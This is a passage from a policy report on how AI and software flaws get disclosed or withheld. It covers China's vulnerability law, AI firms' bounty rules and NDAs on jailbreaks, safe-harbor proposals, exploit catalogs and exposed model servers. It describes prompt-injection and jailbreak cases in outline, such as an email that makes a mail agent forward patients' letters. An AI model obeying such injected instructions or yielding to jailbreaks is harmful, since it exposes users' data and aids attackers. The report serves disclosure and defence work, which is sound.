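A third database, the CNNVD, belongs to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Its count kept rising after 2021. But Cary and Del Rosso could trace every entry to information that was already public, such as a company's website, so the rise told readers nothing new. Behind the scenes, 151 private companies have to give the ministry a minimum number of flaws each year to remain its partners. Added together, the minimums come to at least 1,955 flaws a year, 141 of them critical. (This is a calculation from the membership rules, and nobody outside has counted what the companies actually deliver.)

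### Flaws that may have gone to state hackers

A withheld report matters more if someone uses the flaw before it is published. According to Cary and Del Rosso, the security company Recorded Future published a statistical analysis of the CNNVD in 2017. The company concluded that the Ministry of State Security had probably passed severe flaws to its hacking teams and delayed publishing them. The ministry later removed historical data from the database's website, which made the analysis harder to repeat.

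Cary gave The Record a more specific example. China stopped its researchers from attending foreign hacking contests and set up its own, the Tianfu Cup. Citing MIT Technology Review, he said the government obtained a flaw from the contest within a day and then used it against Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The case shows that the government was willing to exploit an unpublished flaw, but it predates the RMSV and so can't show what the law changed.

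In 2022 Microsoft reported that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and it called this a "likely" result of the RMSV. If Microsoft is right, attacks from China rose while the CNVD's public list shrank, so fewer public reports did not mean fewer attacks. However, Cary and Del Rosso point out that less than a year of data doesn't establish a trend. Microsoft could also count only detected attacks, so better detection could have raised its figure.

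Cary and Del Rosso describe how a reported flaw could reach attackers. The ministry has to share reports with the national emergency team, whose partners can see reports in the CNVD. Those partners include a regional office of the Ministry of State Security and a contractor for the Chinese military. Cary and Del Rosso argue that these organizations would be negligent not to use their access. That is plausible, but they don't trace any particular flaw from a company's report to an attack.

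The same route could also help defenders. If Chinese security companies can read the unpublished reports, they can start watching for attacks before a patch exists. The result might be fewer successful attacks on networks in China and more on networks abroad, where defenders don't know about the flaws.

### What official bodies publish about AI models

The RMSV is still in force, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities*. In *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for lawyers, Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026) list it among China's current cybersecurity rules. The RMSV doesn't mention AI, but it covers hardware and software, which clearly includes the programs around a model. It is less clear whether a jailbreak counts as a flaw in a "network product", and the CVE Program has had much the same dispute.

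One clause forbids researchers to publish details of flaws in the "networks, information systems and equipment" that network operators use, with no exception for flaws the operator has fixed. Read literally, this would cover AI services such as hosted chatbots. A researcher who got a hospital's chatbot to leak letters might have to keep the details secret even after the operator had fixed the flaw.

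Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to AI security. *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), translated by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, notes that the October 2025 amendments add language about state support for making AI programs more secure. The emergency team that runs the CNVD also helped draft a national standard for generative AI security.

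The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute, tests models and publishes some of the results. It is also one of four organizations that oversee the ministry's unpublished database. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from the newsletter ChinAI, describes a test in which CAICT and the company Ant Group found sensitive categories in 6% of DeepSeek R1's reasoning processes. CAICT also reported a 200% increase in one measure of harm, but identified the model only as "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025". A hospital about to buy a Chinese model could not tell from that description whether its model was the one that had done badly.

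The DeepSeek result also shows that official Chinese figures may not measure what a foreign buyer expects. CAICT called the sensitive reasoning a new type of "content security" risk, which concerns what the model writes, whether or not anyone attacks it. An official total that combined such cases with prompt injections could be high even for a model that resists attackers well.

Officials also encourage people to practice attacks. *Over 2,000 teams compete in AI-themed cybersecurity contest* (Cao, 2025) describes a contest that regional authorities organized during China's cybersecurity week. Its subjects included pictures altered to fool a classifier and the security of large models' data. The contest tested participants' skills, so its results rank teams rather than products.

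China also has a self-described counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025. A few months later, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that little about the association was public and published what it called the first comprehensive analysis of it.

### An open literature on attacking models

Chinese researchers have published a lot of work on how to attack AI models, which suggests that China does not censor AI security research as a whole. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Risks in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues) reviews threats to models from training to everyday use. A national research program funded the work, and one of the institutions involved was the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. *M3-SafetyBench* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues),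 also state-funded, is a public test of Chinese language models. *Risk Analysis and Response Strategies of Large Language Models for Security Governance* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes real security cases.

Officials cite this kind of research. CAICT's 2025 report on AI security had authors from the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, two of the bodies that issued the RMSV. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's report cites a German study of jailbreaks and an international list of the ten most critical vulnerabilities in language model applications.

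Chinese companies also publish security findings, some of them embarrassing. In February 2025, when government departments and state-owned companies were rushing to install DeepSeek's models, the security company QiAnXin (2025) reported that 88.9% of the privately hosted models its scans had found were open to anyone on the internet without a password. Outsiders could use these models and in some cases delete them. QiAnXin also cited test results in which DeepSeek failed to withstand prompt injection 86% of the time. It published these criticisms of a famous Chinese product even though it has close ties to the state and runs a vulnerability database that supplies the CNVD.

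Qihoo 360, whose name had nearly disappeared from Microsoft's credits, has published *大模型安全漏洞报告*, a report on security flaws in large models and the software around them, with a list of individual flaws.

Given this literature, blanket censorship is an unlikely explanation for a lack of reports about one Chinese model. But much of the literature covers general methods, average scores or groups of unnamed systems, whereas the RMSV restricts the details of a particular flaw in a particular product. A country's researchers can publish hundreds of papers on jailbreaks while most of those details are kept from the public.

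Chinese AI tools are also finding more flaws that someone must disclose or withhold. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, reported that its model GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, according to SC Media UK's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities*. The company delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks because the model was so capable at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Qihoo 360 claimed 3,432 flaws for its own tool, of which the Chinese government had confirmed 105, or about 3%, according to ThreatCluster's *China's Qihoo 360 Launches AI Models to Compete with US Cybersecurity Tools* (2026), a summary of news reports. The rest may include false alarms or flaws not yet checked, and neither company's total shows how many of the software makers know about the flaws.

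### Secrecy and sanctions in other countries

The United States has no general law that forces companies or researchers to report newly found flaws to the government. But when federal agencies find severe flaws themselves, they use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide case by case whether to tell the maker or keep the flaw for their own hacking. A flaw that an agency keeps won't appear in any public count until someone else finds it. Britain, Australia and Canada have published parts of similar procedures. The main difference between the American process and China's RMSV is that the RMSV also gives the state flaws that private companies find or hear about from researchers.

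Sanctions can unintentionally reduce public reports. If Scott and colleagues are right about Qihoo 360, an American trade restriction reduced Chinese reports about Microsoft's products more in 2020 than China's disclosure law did in its first few months. In 2019, sanctions also led GitHub, the largest site for sharing open source code, to block developers in Iran, Syria and Crimea.

Researchers in democracies can get into legal trouble as well. Scott and colleagues describe a German researcher who was investigated after finding flaws in a political campaign's app, and a reporter whom Missouri threatened with legal action for discovering that a state website exposed thousands of Social Security numbers. In 2022 the US Department of Justice said it would no longer use the main federal hacking law to charge people who test security in good faith. By April of that year, only four of the European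 Union's 27 members had a national policy on coordinated disclosure.

These examples show that other states also discourage or withhold reports, but not to what extent. Scott and colleagues chose China partly because it made one large change on a clear date, whereas Europe's rules varied by country. Neither Atlantic Council study examines Russia.

### How far the software evidence applies to AI

The evidence applies most directly to the ordinary software that surrounds a model. If a Chinese company makes a mail program with an AI assistant, the RMSV governs flaws in the mail program just as it does flaws in an industrial controller. The absence of such flaws from the CNVD is weak evidence to a buyer that the program is secure, since an entire section of that database nearly stopped publishing.

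A lack of public reports from China matters less for an open-weight model if competent foreign testers, such as CAISI, have examined the same version. But foreign testers can't examine the prompts, filters and logs of the developer's own service, and the clause on operators' systems could keep Chinese researchers from describing what they find there.

The publication rule would be harsher for jailbreaks than for software if it were applied strictly, because it ties publication to a fix and many jailbreaks never get a complete one. Researchers might never be allowed to publish. The open Chinese literature suggests that the authorities don't apply the rule this way, at least to academic work on general methods. The fall of 90% or more in reports of industrial flaws is therefore not good evidence that a similar share of Chinese jailbreak reports is missing.

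A fall in AI reports would also be harder to detect. Scott and colleagues could study Microsoft because it had recorded thousands of fixes along with the names of the people who found the flaws. If a developer retrains its model after someone reports a jailbreak but issues no CVE entry or public thanks, researchers can't count that report in a comparison of credits before and after a new law.

The software studies also don't measure how many attacks there are on Chinese AI systems. The RMSV mainly controls information about flaws, and both studies counted flaws or credits. A hospital that uses a hosted Chinese assistant would need to know how often intruders had tried to access its patients' letters, and perhaps only the service's operator has the logs needed to find out.

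## How AI companies' disclosure rules shape what becomes public

China restricts the publication of flaws by law, and a company can impose similar restrictions by contract. The company decides which flaws outsiders may look for, whether anyone reads their reports, and when they may publish. Two equally vulnerable products can therefore have very different public records if one company's rules are stricter.

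### What 264 vendors accept

In *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, Piao, Li and Woods of the University of Edinburgh compared the disclosure rules of 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the companies from nine product lists by the market research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's rules on its website, in web searches, on the main bug bounty platforms (which handle payments to outsiders who report flaws) and in a directory of security contact files.

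At 96 companies, or 36%, they found no way to report a flaw. About 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% accepted reports without paying, and the other 8% offered little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies, or 18%, mentioned AI flaws at all. The researchers counted how often these companies' rules accepted or excluded each kind of flaw:

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized access to data, accounts or functions | 19 | 0 |
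| Copying a model by querying it | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Made-up answers (hallucinations) | 1 | 6 |

These numbers are small (the 27% of vendors that accept jailbreak reports, for example, are three companies out of 11), but the pattern is plausible. Companies readily accept reports of flaws that hurt them or their paying customers, such as model theft, and are less willing to accept reports of bad output. Google said it rejected jailbreak reports because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. That is reasonable when a chatbot swears at a user who asked it to, but instructions for a weapon can hurt people who have never used the chatbot.

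The study sorts the companies into three groups. It calls 46 "proactive" because they explain how to report AI flaws, although eight of these only direct people to a separate, unpaid channel. Another 115 are "silent" because they accept reports but have no rules of their own about AI. It calls the remaining 103 "restrictive", which is a little misleading because only seven refuse AI reports outright. The other 96 have no reporting channel at all, and many may be young companies that haven't set one up.

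A company with no rules about AI flaws may still fix and disclose them. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had none, but it fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code and published an advisory. The study also lacks data on ten private bounty programs and on flaws that companies found and fixed themselves.

Companies generally changed their disclosure rules after researchers and the press raised the problems. In 2016, researchers published the first attack that copied a model through queries, but no company explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. The delay was much shorter for prompt injection. Companies may have accepted and acted on these reports under their general rules before those rules mentioned AI, so the dates show only when researchers could be sure their reports were welcome.

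Discrimination, toxic output and misinformation made up 41% of the public AI incidents involving these companies, but only about 5% of the companies accepted reports of such problems. Someone who relied on company advisories would therefore miss most of what newspapers were reporting. Someone who relied on newspapers would seldom learn of a prompt injection that a company had quietly fixed.

### A prompt injection and a jailbreak at OpenAI

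Suppose the hospital from earlier sections uses OpenAI's ChatGPT agent to sort its mail, and a researcher finds an email that makes the agent forward patients' letters. She can report it to the public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI opened in March 2026, which covers this kind of prompt injection if the attack works at least half the time.

That threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some serious attacks. If her email works 30% of the time, it fails the test, but a criminal who sent five such emails would have an 83% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. OpenAI may still accept other reports case by case.

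If OpenAI accepts the report, it can change the agent on its own servers. Under its CVE policy, a hosted product is unlikely to get an entry, so there would be a public account only if the researcher wrote one.

Now suppose she finds a jailbreak that makes the same agent explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The public program excludes jailbreaks, so she has to wait for one of OpenAI's private campaigns and apply to join. The campaign described in OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) covered only ChatGPT agent and required a single prompt that would make it answer all ten questions in a set on biology and chemistry.

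If OpenAI accepts her, she has to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) quotes its terms: "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications are covered by NDA." OpenAI then grades the jailbreak against criteria she can't see. It may pay her and fix the problem, but it doesn't have to tell the public, and its CVE policy excludes jailbreaks. So hers may be the more dangerous of the two pieces of research, and she may be the only outsider who knows about it.

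Disclosure rules were less developed in 2024. No technology company then had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbot output, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Private programs give skilled people a reason to look for jailbreaks and report them to the developer. They probably lead to more fixes, though outsiders can't count those fixes.

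### Fixed flaws that nobody may describe

Anthropic's bounty for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological and nuclear weapons has a similar clause. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants may not disclose jailbreaks, "even resolved ones", without the company's consent. Anthropic can therefore pay for a jailbreak, fix it and keep it permanently secret. Outsiders can't easily document how often this happens because the people who know have agreed not to disclose it.

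Some of this secrecy does little harm. One of Anthropic's programs tested safety filters it hadn't yet deployed, so no customer was exposed to the flaws people found. According to Anthropic's help pages, its current program covers jailbreaks of its Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs. The company pays at its own discretion, using an internal grading scale.

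A bounty platform's rules can stop researchers from publishing even the reports a company has rejected. HackerOne, which runs bounty programs for many companies, lets them disable disclosure. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards*, researchers then may not publish any report, including one the company has marked "Not Applicable". A company can decide that a jailbreak isn't a flaw and still forbid the finder to tell anyone about it. This is hard to justify on security grounds, because publishing the report wouldn't help attackers if it really describes no flaw.

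Companies give several reasons for not treating jailbreaks like ordinary bugs. OpenAI has argued that they "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly", and Meta has argued that some problems with AI output can't be reproduced consistently. Google has said that fixes require long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples.

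Both sides may be right about different cases, and neither argument is a reason to hide that someone found a jailbreak.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that companies ignore reports because a written record could help someone sue them. As evidence, they mention that in April 2026 OpenAI supported a bill to limit liability for mass harm, a position it later softened. This shows that OpenAI was worried about liability, but not that anyone ignored a report for that reason. An overworked safety team would explain the silence equally well.

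In one case in October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. He used the address the company gives for such problems and included screenshots with redacted instructions for a highly destructive chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Someone may have read the email and fixed the flaw, but neither he nor anyone deciding whether to use the model had a way of knowing.

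### The jailbreak that led to a public program

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the US government shut down access to it because of an alleged jailbreak that helped with hacking. Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It considered the jailbreaks it had seen either harmless or minor.

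The public learned that someone had reported a jailbreak, and roughly how it worked, only because the government intervened. Outsiders couldn't judge how serious it was because neither side had published the evidence and there was no agreed scale for measuring severity.

When it restored access, Anthropic published a detailed list of the hacking requests its filters were meant to block, together with a draft severity scale for jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies. The scale has five levels, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort an attack takes, and how easily attackers can learn the technique. Anthropic can raise the level if it thinks the formula understates the danger, but can't lower it.

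The last factor makes the scale awkward for comparing models. A jailbreak that anyone can find online gets the full score for ease of discovery, but the same jailbreak gets zero if a trusted finder keeps it confidential. This makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond, but a company whose testers all sign NDAs could get lower severity scores than a rival with identical flaws. Scoring a jailbreak zero also means assuming that nobody else has found it, and the online store flaw showed how unsafe that assumption can be.

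Anthropic also opened a program for hacking-related jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit one without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected developers. The program pays nothing and doesn't cover biological or chemical weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference in treatment reflects political pressure more than the size of the danger. The timing supports their view, although instructions for making a pathogen may also be harder to discuss safely than a hacking technique.

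For ordinary software flaws, Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them to wait for its written confirmation before telling anyone else that a flaw exists. The wait has no fixed end date. Under its older program, Anthropic did promise never to try to stop researchers from reporting similar flaws in other companies' services.

### Researchers who could lose their accounts

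*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) found that leading AI companies' terms of service prohibited most research into jailbreaks and similar flaws, so researchers could break the rules before they had anything to report. It reports that some researchers lost their accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing research in the public interest. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was studying whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars in lost subscriptions, and the company's bans on credit cards and email addresses made it harder to open new accounts.

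The threat of suspension affects which models researchers study. In their experience, most independent testing involved Meta's Llama models, which researchers could run on their own computers, or OpenAI's models, which were popular and for which OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. A model from a stricter company could therefore have had fewer public reports simply because testers feared losing access to it.

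Some researchers also chose less sensitive subjects or shared their results only with close contacts. These observations come from informal discussions among people who went ahead with the research, so they leave out anyone who was too worried to start.

Longpre and colleagues proposed two kinds of safe harbor for researchers. Under the legal kind, a company promises not to sue those who follow its rules for coordinated disclosure. The technical kind protects researchers' accounts. A university or another independent body could approve researchers in advance, or the company could offer a proper appeal after a suspension.

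Under the proposal, protection would depend on what people did, so criminals wouldn't qualify just by claiming to be researchers. Someone who sold a jailbreak or stole data would lose protection for breaking the rules. But an account filter can't always predict what a user will do with an answer, so a developer that stops suspending suspicious accounts may let some attackers continue for longer. Advance approval reduces this risk but excludes people who don't know the right institution.

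The proposal also says that a company shouldn't be the only judge of good faith. In 2024, Anthropic and Meta reserved that judgment for themselves. OpenAI broadened its safe harbor to cover academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, although the exact scope remained unclear. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) still found no major developer that fully protected outside testers.

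A company's promise not to sue researchers covers only its own lawsuits. Researchers worry in particular about two US laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorized access to computers, and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids getting around technical locks on copyrighted works. Companies can sue under both, and some violations are crimes. When the New York Times sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI argued in its defense that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

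The Justice Department's 2022 promise not to prosecute good-faith researchers covers people who test for a "security flaw or vulnerability". That includes testing for a prompt injection that leaks letters, but much less clearly includes trying to make a chatbot produce hate speech. HackerOne's chief legal officer said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

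In January 2026, HackerOne (2026) published a standard safe harbor for AI testing. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over authorized research and to support researchers if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and HackerOne has a commercial interest in more testing. Still, a standard text helps researchers who would otherwise need a lawyer to compare each company's terms.

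### Telling every developer that has the same flaw

Even a well-protected researcher may report a flaw to only one of the companies whose models share it, and the hospital's mail program may use a model from a company she has never dealt with.

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarizes a plan for reporting AI flaws that 34 researchers and practitioners proposed in 2025. People who find a flaw would fill out a standard form that identifies the system and describes the flaw, how to reproduce it and which of the developer's policies it violates. For flaws in a model's output, they would also measure how often the bad output appears. A report that a jailbreak worked in 30 of 200 attempts is much more informative than a screenshot of one success, because another tester can check the rate and the developer can see whether a fix has lowered it.

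Developers would open reporting programs that cover safety as well as security, and a central body would forward each report of a flaw to the affected model developers, app makers and hosting services. The public would learn about the flaw after a delay.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar scheme in two stages. Developers would first narrow their NDAs, publish their grading criteria, accept jailbreak reports all year and share jailbreaks with each other. Later, an independent clearinghouse would receive and grade reports, notify all affected companies at once, and publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long the fixes took. Those figures would be far more useful to a purchasing officer than today's counts, especially if the clearinghouse also recorded how much testing each model had received.

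Both authors have found jailbreaks, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers and governments, so they would benefit from better terms for testers. That doesn't make their description of the NDAs less accurate, but a developer might describe the drawbacks differently. They also say little about the risk that a clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, so a break-in there could do more damage than a leak from one company.

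For ordinary software, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between the people who find flaws and the software's makers since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. The tool is at an early stage and works only if developers respond.

Bieringer and colleagues doubt that a disclosure process built around patches can simply be applied to AI flaws. If there is no patch to wait for, it is unclear what the delay before publication is for or when it should end. The process also depends on flaws being rare enough for engineers, lawyers and press officers to handle each one, whereas every rewording of a prompt could produce a new report.

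Secrecy about a model also makes reported flaws harder to verify. Anyone with a copy of a program can confirm a bug in it, but another company can't reproduce a flaw that depends on confidential weights or training data. Bieringer and colleagues suggest finding the underlying mechanism and demonstrating it on a public model. For example, if a certain string makes a secret model repeat its training data, someone could show that a similar string works on an open one. This would warn other developers without exposing the original model, but only if the finder has identified the cause correctly, which the researchers admit may be impossible.

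One proposal for flaws without a clean fix is to collect harmful inputs and share them in batches. Developers could use a batch to train their next set of defenses, and would have time to restrict access to the model before the batch was published. The number of publications would then be an even poorer measure of how much is public than it is now, since a single batch might contain thousands of working prompts.

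They also argue that reporting should focus on which weaknesses attackers use, because everyone already knows that nearly all models have weaknesses. I think this goes too far. UK AISI found a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to jailbreak two models, which is useful information about vulnerabilities even if nobody has attacked either model. A hospital would want to know both how hard its AI assistant is to jailbreak and whether anyone has tried.

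### When payment and AI tools inflate the number of reports

Generous rules can inflate a count of reports. Bounties attract more reports, as intended, but some people will submit anything that might earn money. AI tools have already flooded open-source maintainers with reports, and they make it easy to produce one that looks convincing, whether or not the flaw exists.

A large number of bad reports can even reduce the number of flaws that become public. Suppose a company receives 200 reports a year, of which 40 are real, and its staff check them all. It then doubles its rewards and gets 1,000 reports, of which 50 are real. If the staff have time to check only 500, chosen at random, they will find about 25 of the real ones. Researchers have found more flaws, but the company publishes 25 advisories instead of 40. Someone who saw only the advisories might think the product had improved.

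Changes in pay can also shift bug hunters' attention between products. The Edinburgh researchers found 33 bounty programs that publish prices for AI flaws. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most comparable software flaws, four paid less, and 20 paid the same. If a company moves its AI products into a higher price band, reports of flaws in them may increase because people have switched from looking for other bugs.

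Companies can limit bad reports in several ways, but each can also keep out good ones. OpenAI's 50% rule excludes flukes but also some usable attacks. At least one company in the Edinburgh study requires people to say whether they used AI to write a report, which helps only if they are honest. A program that pays nothing is less attractive to people who submit junk for money, but a skilled finder may sell a dangerous jailbreak to a criminal instead.

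The two reform proposals also differ on whether a finder can stay anonymous. Longpre and Appel want developers to accept anonymous reports, which would protect people who fear a lawsuit. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe would check submitters' identities, making it easier to block someone who sends hundreds of false reports. A safe harbor would make identity checks less frightening, so the clearinghouse depends partly on the legal changes Longpre and Appel propose.

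### What outsiders can learn under each rule

The rules differ in how much they let outsiders learn about a flaw, beyond the fact that it exists:

| Rule | Does the public learn that the flaw exists? | How it works? | Whether it was fixed? | Do other developers find out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reporting channel | Only if the finder publishes it | Only if the finder publishes it | Only if someone tests again | Only if the finder tells them |
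| Private jailbreak bounties at OpenAI and Anthropic | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | Only with the company's consent | The finder has no clear right to tell them |
| Anthropic's hacking program for Fable 5 | Yes, if the finder publishes after agreeing on timing | The finder may explain it | The finder or Anthropic may say | The finder may tell them |
| Proposed clearinghouse | Yes, at least in published totals | After a delay, in outline | Yes, through repair times | Yes, all at the same time |

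The last column can differ from the others because developers can share flaws without telling the public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group with an agreement for exchanging such information. If they use it well, a jailbreak reported to one company could lead to repairs at all three with no public report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members share, since outsiders can't currently tell whether the agreement is being used.

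A company can reveal that a flaw exists without revealing how it works. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains the public ledger that the company keeps for its own security findings. Before revealing a finding, Anthropic publishes only a date and a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. Readers can't reconstruct the report from the hash, but once the report comes out, they can use the hash to check that nobody has changed it.

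A developer could do the same for jailbreaks that outsiders report. The public would see how many reports the developer had received and how long each had stayed secret, but attackers would learn nothing about the prompts. The developer could still leave a report off the list, so the finder would also need the right to publish a hash. An NDA that covers all "findings" and "communications" might prohibit this.

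## Exploit catalogs, internet scans and decoy systems

Outsiders can learn about some attacks even if the victim and the developer publish nothing. Security companies put decoy servers online and record what arrives. Researchers scan the internet for AI servers that anyone can reach, and catalogs collect evidence of attacks from many observers. None of this requires signing a developer's NDA. But these methods have blind spots, the largest being attacks written in ordinary language.

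### Few known attacks on flaws that AI tools found

Like the US agency CISA, the security company VulnCheck keeps a catalog of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 vulnerabilities to its catalog in the first half of 2026. The first evidence of exploitation came from 79 sources, including VulnCheck's own decoys and companies that protect WordPress sites.

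Garrity checked whether attackers were using the many flaws that AI tools had begun to find. He combined a Berkeley research group's list with his own list of flaws credited to Anthropic. The catalog included confirmed attacks on 14 of the 1,061 vulnerabilities in the combined list, or 1.3%.

He concludes that attackers use AI-discovered flaws about as often as any others, because the ratio for all flaws was 1.4%. That figure is the 495 newly cataloged flaws divided by all the CVE entries published in the same six months. The comparison is loose because 148 of the 495 had been public for more than a year before anyone saw an attack. Without those, the ratio for recent flaws is at most about 1.0%. And with only 14 cases, the true rate for AI-discovered flaws could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%, which is too wide a range to tell whether attackers prefer these flaws or avoid them.

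Garrity also looked at Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic said Claude had produced 23,019 findings. Anthropic's public ledger opened in May with 1,611 entries and hadn't grown by Garrity's report, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's disclosure deadline. He traced 126 findings to published CVE entries and found a confirmed attack on one of them.

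One attack in 126 findings is a more meaningful rate than one in 23,019, because only 126 of the findings have CVE numbers. Exploit catalogs track attacks by CVE number, so they could hardly have recorded an attack on any of the other 22,893, many of which may be false alarms or minor bugs.

The low numbers may mean that attackers leave most new flaws alone. Roughly 200 flaws had confirmed attacks within 31 days of publication, about the same as the 196 and 194 that Garrity gives for 2024 and 2025, even though the number of new CVE entries had risen by 45% in six months. Attackers need only a few useful flaws to get into many networks. The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) also points out that software makers had found and fixed many of the new flaws themselves.

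However, the number would also stay at about 200 if observers only had the time and equipment to confirm about that many. A larger network of decoys might have caught more.

The evidence also tends to come late. For the median flaw in the catalog, 80 days passed between publication and a confirmed attack. Glasswing started in April, and similar programs from Microsoft and OpenAI started in May. Many of the flaws they found had therefore been public for only a few weeks when Garrity counted, so his figure of 14 will probably rise.

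VulnCheck sells data about exploited flaws, so it benefits if customers think free government lists are incomplete. It benefits less obviously from its conclusion that AI bug hunting is "overhyped." Registered users can access the company's catalog for free and check the entries.

### The Langflow flaws that the government didn't list

Of the 495 flaws, 28 were in AI products. VulnCheck saw attacks on 10 of these through its own decoys, which are real machines running vulnerable software. The evidence of attacks on the other 18 came from elsewhere. Perhaps the attackers never found VulnCheck's decoys, or perhaps the company had no decoy running those products. VulnCheck specializes in watching for attacks, but its decoys didn't record any on most of the AI flaws it knew attackers were using.

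Two of the flaws it did see were in Langflow, an open-source tool for building AI applications with little programming. The security company Tenable had found one of them, CVE-2026-5027. Langflow didn't properly check the names of uploaded files, so an attacker could write a file anywhere on the server. Tenable tried to contact the maintainers three times in January and February and published the flaw in late March, according to The Hacker News (2026). The Stack (2026) reports that the maintainers took six months to acknowledge the flaw and release a fix.

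VulnCheck saw attackers use both Langflow flaws to break in. The attackers collected login credentials, probably for services such as OpenAI and Claude, installed programs that mine cryptocurrency, and tried to reach other machines on the network. Yet neither flaw was in CISA's catalog when Garrity wrote his report.

CISA had listed an earlier Langflow flaw, according to Qualys' *CISA Added Langflow Vulnerability to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog (CVE-2026-33017)*, and it added another on 4 August, according to Field Effect (2026). The August flaw affected versions up to 1.10.0, so a hospital that had installed version 1.9.0 to fix Tenable's flaw would have had to update again.

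The gap extends beyond Langflow. VulnCheck's decoys recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 flaws, but CISA's catalog contained only 12 of those 61. CISA may have wanted more evidence than activity on one company's decoys. Still, a hospital that treated the catalog as complete would have had no warning about the other 49.

Even a complete catalog of this kind would contain little information about attacks on models themselves. The AI products in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) include Ollama, LiteLLM, MLflow and n8n, which people use to run models or connect them to other software. Jailbreaks rarely get CVE entries, so criminals could use one every day without changing the catalog's count.

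### Entries that nobody has analyzed

NIST runs the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes CVE entries and adds details such as a severity score and a standardized list of the affected products. On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to do this for every entry. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, reports that NIST now prioritizes flaws listed in CISA's catalog and flaws in software the federal government uses or in certain critical software. NIST marked older entries in its backlog "Not Scheduled", about 29,000 of them by an outside count.

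NIST was struggling with the volume of submissions, which had grown by 263% between 2020 and 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, submissions were almost a third higher than a year earlier.

The unanalyzed entries are still public, so the decision doesn't lower the total number of CVE entries, but it can lower the number a user sees. Many security programs compare the software on a network with the NVD's product lists. If entries lack these lists, a program may report no known flaws in a product that has several.

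The decision also makes CISA's omissions more important. When CISA lists a flaw, NIST aims to analyze it within one business day. If CISA misses a flaw in an AI tool that no federal agency uses, the NVD entry may stay incomplete indefinitely, even while attackers exploit the flaw. The hospital's purchasing officer should therefore ask what data a security scan used before accepting a clean result.

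### AI servers that anyone can reach

Internet scans don't depend on anyone reporting a flaw. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for servers running Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models on one's own machines. Ollama has no built-in password check. A standard installation accepts requests only from the same computer, but the official version for Docker, a system for packaging software, accepts them from anywhere unless a firewall blocks them.

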